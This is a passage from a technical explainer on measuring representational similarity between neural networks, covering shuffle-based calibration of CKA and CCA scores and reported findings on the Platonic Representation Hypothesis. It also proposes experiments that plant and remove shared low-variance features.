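As noted earlier, shuffling the rows of one activation matrix gives an estimate of the chance level. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić turn this into a correction for any similarity score. They compute the observed score $s$ and the scores $s^{(1)},\dots,s^{(K)}$ from $K$ shuffles, sort all $K+1$ values, and take the value at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles and $\alpha=0.05$, this is the 191st of 201 values. The calibrated score is

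$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, usually 1. A perfect match stays at 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. For example, an observed score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.41 becomes 0.32. They also report a $p$-value,

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{k: s^{(k)}\ge s\}}{K+1}.$$

Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs to choose from, so their best match is higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by applying the same shuffle to all layers and recalculating the best match each time. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure.

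They applied it to the claim that vision and language models become more alike as they become more capable. Using 1,024 images with matching texts and 204 pairs of models, they compared a layer's "global" similarity with a neighbour score, which is the average share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of models.

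| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The apparent convergence on global scores therefore largely disappeared, while the convergence in nearest neighbours remained. All 204 pairs of models were still more similar globally than chance, but their calibrated similarity no longer rose steadily with capability.

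The CCA scores behaved differently from CKA when Gröger and colleagues applied them to unrelated random data. Mean CCA peaked when the width was close to the number of inputs, then fell as the width grew further. PWCCA rose to near its maximum once the width reached the number of inputs and stayed there. SVCCA hardly changed with width because it first reduced the data to a small, fixed number of dimensions. Calibration reduced all three scores to zero.

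The fall in mean CCA is surprising because every canonical correlation is forced to 1 when both layers are wider than the sample. Dividing the sum of the correlations by the width could explain the fall, since about $n$ correlations of 1 divided by $d$ neurons gives $n/d$, which matches the reported rate of decline. Shuffling doesn't help full CCA in such layers, because the real and shuffled pairings give the same correlations.

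SVCCA also lost its upward trend on the real models after calibration. Gröger and colleagues tested this only for the DINOv2 family of vision models, because each shuffle requires a new matrix decomposition. They don't quantify the strength of the trend.

Their results provide little evidence about shared low-variance features, though. Calibration removes chance similarity from a score but can't restore directions that PCA has dropped. Nearest neighbours depend mainly on high-variance directions, since a feature with 0.5% of the variance contributes only 0.5% of the average squared distance between inputs. Two models could therefore have most neighbours in common whether or not they share such a feature.

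Shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so when there are several tokens per document, it is safer to shuffle whole documents of equal length. To count how many directions two networks share, a researcher needs to test the canonical correlations one at a time, removing the earlier pairs before each new test. *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2020) shows that simple shuffling gives too many false positives for every correlation after the first, because it ignores the variation that earlier pairs have already explained.

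### Planting a feature of known size

Planting a shared feature in the data would show how small a feature a method could have found, which none of these checks does. The design below is a proposal, not a published experiment. The closest published tests, such as the simulations by Abdelaleem and colleagues, use entirely artificial data. Those simulations include no non-Gaussian method. *Evaluating permutation-based inference for partial least squares analysis of neuroimaging data* is a useful template because it generates 100 datasets at each of ten sample sizes between 10 and 10,000 and counts how often a test detects the known effect.

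The background would be real activations from two networks, for example two layers of 768 neurons. Shuffling the documents in one network removes everything the two share but keeps realistic variances and distributions. The researcher then picks a minor principal direction $v$ of the centred matrix $X$ and replaces the activations along it:

$$X'=X-Xvv^\top+\sqrt{s\,V_X}\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,f+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_X\right)v^\top.$$

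Here $f$ is the planted feature and $e_X$ is private noise, both with variance one, and $V_X$ is the combined variance of the other directions. The second network receives the same $f$ with its own noise and direction. The planted feature has a share of about $s$ of the variance and a true canonical correlation of $\rho$. Suitable values of $s$ are 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, each tested with a Gaussian feature and with one that is on for 1% of inputs.

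Four methods would then search for it: SVCCA, full CCA, ridge CCA, and ICA on each whitened network followed by matching, as in the first steps of SING but with inputs as samples. Each would be scored by the correlation between its best readout and $f$ on new inputs. For $\rho=0.9$ and an SVCCA cut that keeps 200 directions, the formulas given earlier predict roughly the following:

| Planted feature | SVCCA | Full CCA | Ridge CCA | ICA, then matching |
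|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cutoff, Gaussian | From 450 inputs | From 1,700 | With a suitable penalty | Not found |
| Above the cutoff, rare | From 450 inputs | From 1,700 | With a suitable penalty | From 7,700 at the earliest |
| Below the cutoff, Gaussian | Not found | From 1,700 | If the penalty is small | Not found |
| Below the cutoff, rare | Not found | From 1,700 | If the penalty is small | From 7,700 at the earliest |

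The ICA figure is the point where the planted feature's excess kurtosis, about 77 after the added noise, exceeds the highest value a search could find in Gaussian noise. Real activations contain other non-Gaussian features and dependent inputs, so all the thresholds could be higher.

Defenders of truncation would expect SVCCA's advantage in small samples to matter more than its failures below the cutoff, and critics would expect the opposite. The experiment can measure both effects, but it can't show where real shared features lie relative to the cutoff. Finding that out requires running full CCA on the original, unshuffled pairing and testing the matches on new inputs.

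The table also predicts that non-Gaussianity won't help to detect a single feature, because CCA needs fewer inputs than ICA. If ICA found rare features with fewer inputs than CCA, that would be a strong argument for SING's order of steps. A fairer test of non-Gaussianity's main advantage is to plant two rare features with the same canonical correlation. CCA may then return equal mixtures of the two, as in the earlier example, and each mixture would have a correlation of only about 0.67 with either feature. Running ICA on the two directions that CCA finds should raise this to about 0.95. With a third network, the comparison could also include Shared ICA.

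A variant of the test adds the feature to existing noise instead of replacing the activity along a direction. Swain and colleagues give formulas for this case when the noise has variance one in every direction. With 768 neurons and 10,000 inputs, PCA on each network can detect a shared signal only if its variance is at least 0.35. PCA on the two networks' activations placed side by side can detect it at a variance of 0.27 in each network. Adding the feature along a direction that overlaps with large private directions would also test whether truncation loses features that are not small.

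Testing CKA and Procrustes may not require real activations. In experiments by Cloos and colleagues, random Gaussian data with the same variances as the brain recordings predicted well how high each score had to be before the adjusted data captured a given principal component. So a researcher can estimate from a layer's variances alone which components a given score could miss.

### Removing a shared feature

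Once CCA has found a shared low-variance feature, a researcher can remove it from each network and see whether the output changes. Raghu and colleagues did not test any single feature this way in their 2017 experiments.

Deleting the direction given by the CCA weights is not enough, because the weights describe how to read the feature, not how it is spread over the neurons. If $a$ is scaled so that $a^\top\Sigma_{XX}\,a=1$, and $\bar x$ is the average activation, the following change removes the feature:

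$$x'=x-\Sigma_{XX}\,a\;a^\top(x-\bar x).$$

Afterwards, no weighted sum of the neurons correlates with the original feature. In the earlier example with $x_1=f+g$ and $x_2=f+0.9g$, the procedure correctly leaves $g$ and $0.9g$. Projecting out the weights $(-9,10)$ would instead leave a mixture of $f$ and $g$ in both neurons.

Removing a low-variance feature causes only a small change, so its effect should be compared with the effects of an equally large change in a random direction and of removing a private feature with the same variance. The test should also include enough inputs where the feature is active. If a feature is active for 1% of inputs and matters only then, averaging over all inputs makes its effect look a hundred times smaller.

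If removing the feature harms both networks more than the controls do, truncation has hidden something that both networks use. If it harms only one, both networks have the feature but only one uses it. If it harms neither, the feature may be a by-product of the inputs, or later layers may get the same information another way. In that case, SVCCA still underestimates what the activations share, but the error matters less for studying behaviour.

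Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, show why a test should also check what kind of harm removing a feature causes. They trained small Transformers to do arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 112 in two "languages" that shared no tokens. When the models learned only addition, the two languages represented their answers in closely overlapping eight-dimensional subspaces, and the models relied on this shared subspace. But the directions for the same number in the two languages had an average cosine similarity of only 0.015. This similarity rose to 0.843 when the models also learned to pick the larger of two numbers. Removing the shared subspace from the addition-only models would harm performance in both languages, even though the languages represent the same number differently. Stronger evidence that two networks use a feature in the same way is that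 removing it changes their answers on the same inputs and in the same direction.
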